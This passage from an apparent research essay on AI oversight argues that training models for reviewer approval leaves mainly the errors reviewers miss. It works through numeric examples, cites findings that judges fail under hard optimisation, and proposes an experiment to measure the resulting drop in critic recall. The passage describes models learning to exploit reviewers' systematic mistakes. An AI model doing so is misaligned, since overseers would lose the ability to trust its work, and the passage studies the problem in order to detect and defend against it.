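Bowkis and colleagues make the argument most specific to AI. They expect training for approval to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors in a model's reports, and training removes 72 of those 80 but none of the 20 they miss. Reviewers then miss 20 of the remaining 28 errors, or 71%, up from 20% before training.

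When a domain has an oracle, developers can also use it to train the author model, which removes many errors that human reviewers would have missed. Those errors stay in work from domains without an oracle. A critic could therefore train on work with few such errors and then review work where they make up most of the remaining errors.

How serious this is depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are random or systematic. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that human raters, reward models and AI judges all fail if a model optimises against them hard enough. When a judge's scores have a correlation of *ρ* with true quality, choosing the highest-scoring candidate yields a fraction *ρ* of the improvement a perfect judge would give. In the paper's simulation, with a correlation of 0.5 and 4,096 candidates, the fraction was 50.2%. Random mistakes therefore lost half of the possible improvement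 but didn't make the work worse. The danger comes from systematic mistakes, which a model can learn to exploit.

Experimenters can reproduce this situation in a domain that has an oracle. In the withheld domain, they would train the author to win approval from weak reviewers without using the oracle's labels, much as Wen and colleagues did with programs. The critic would then review work the author produced before and after this training. If recall fell from 80% on the earlier work to 40% on the later work, the 80% figure would be a poor guide to any domain where developers train on approval because they have nothing better.
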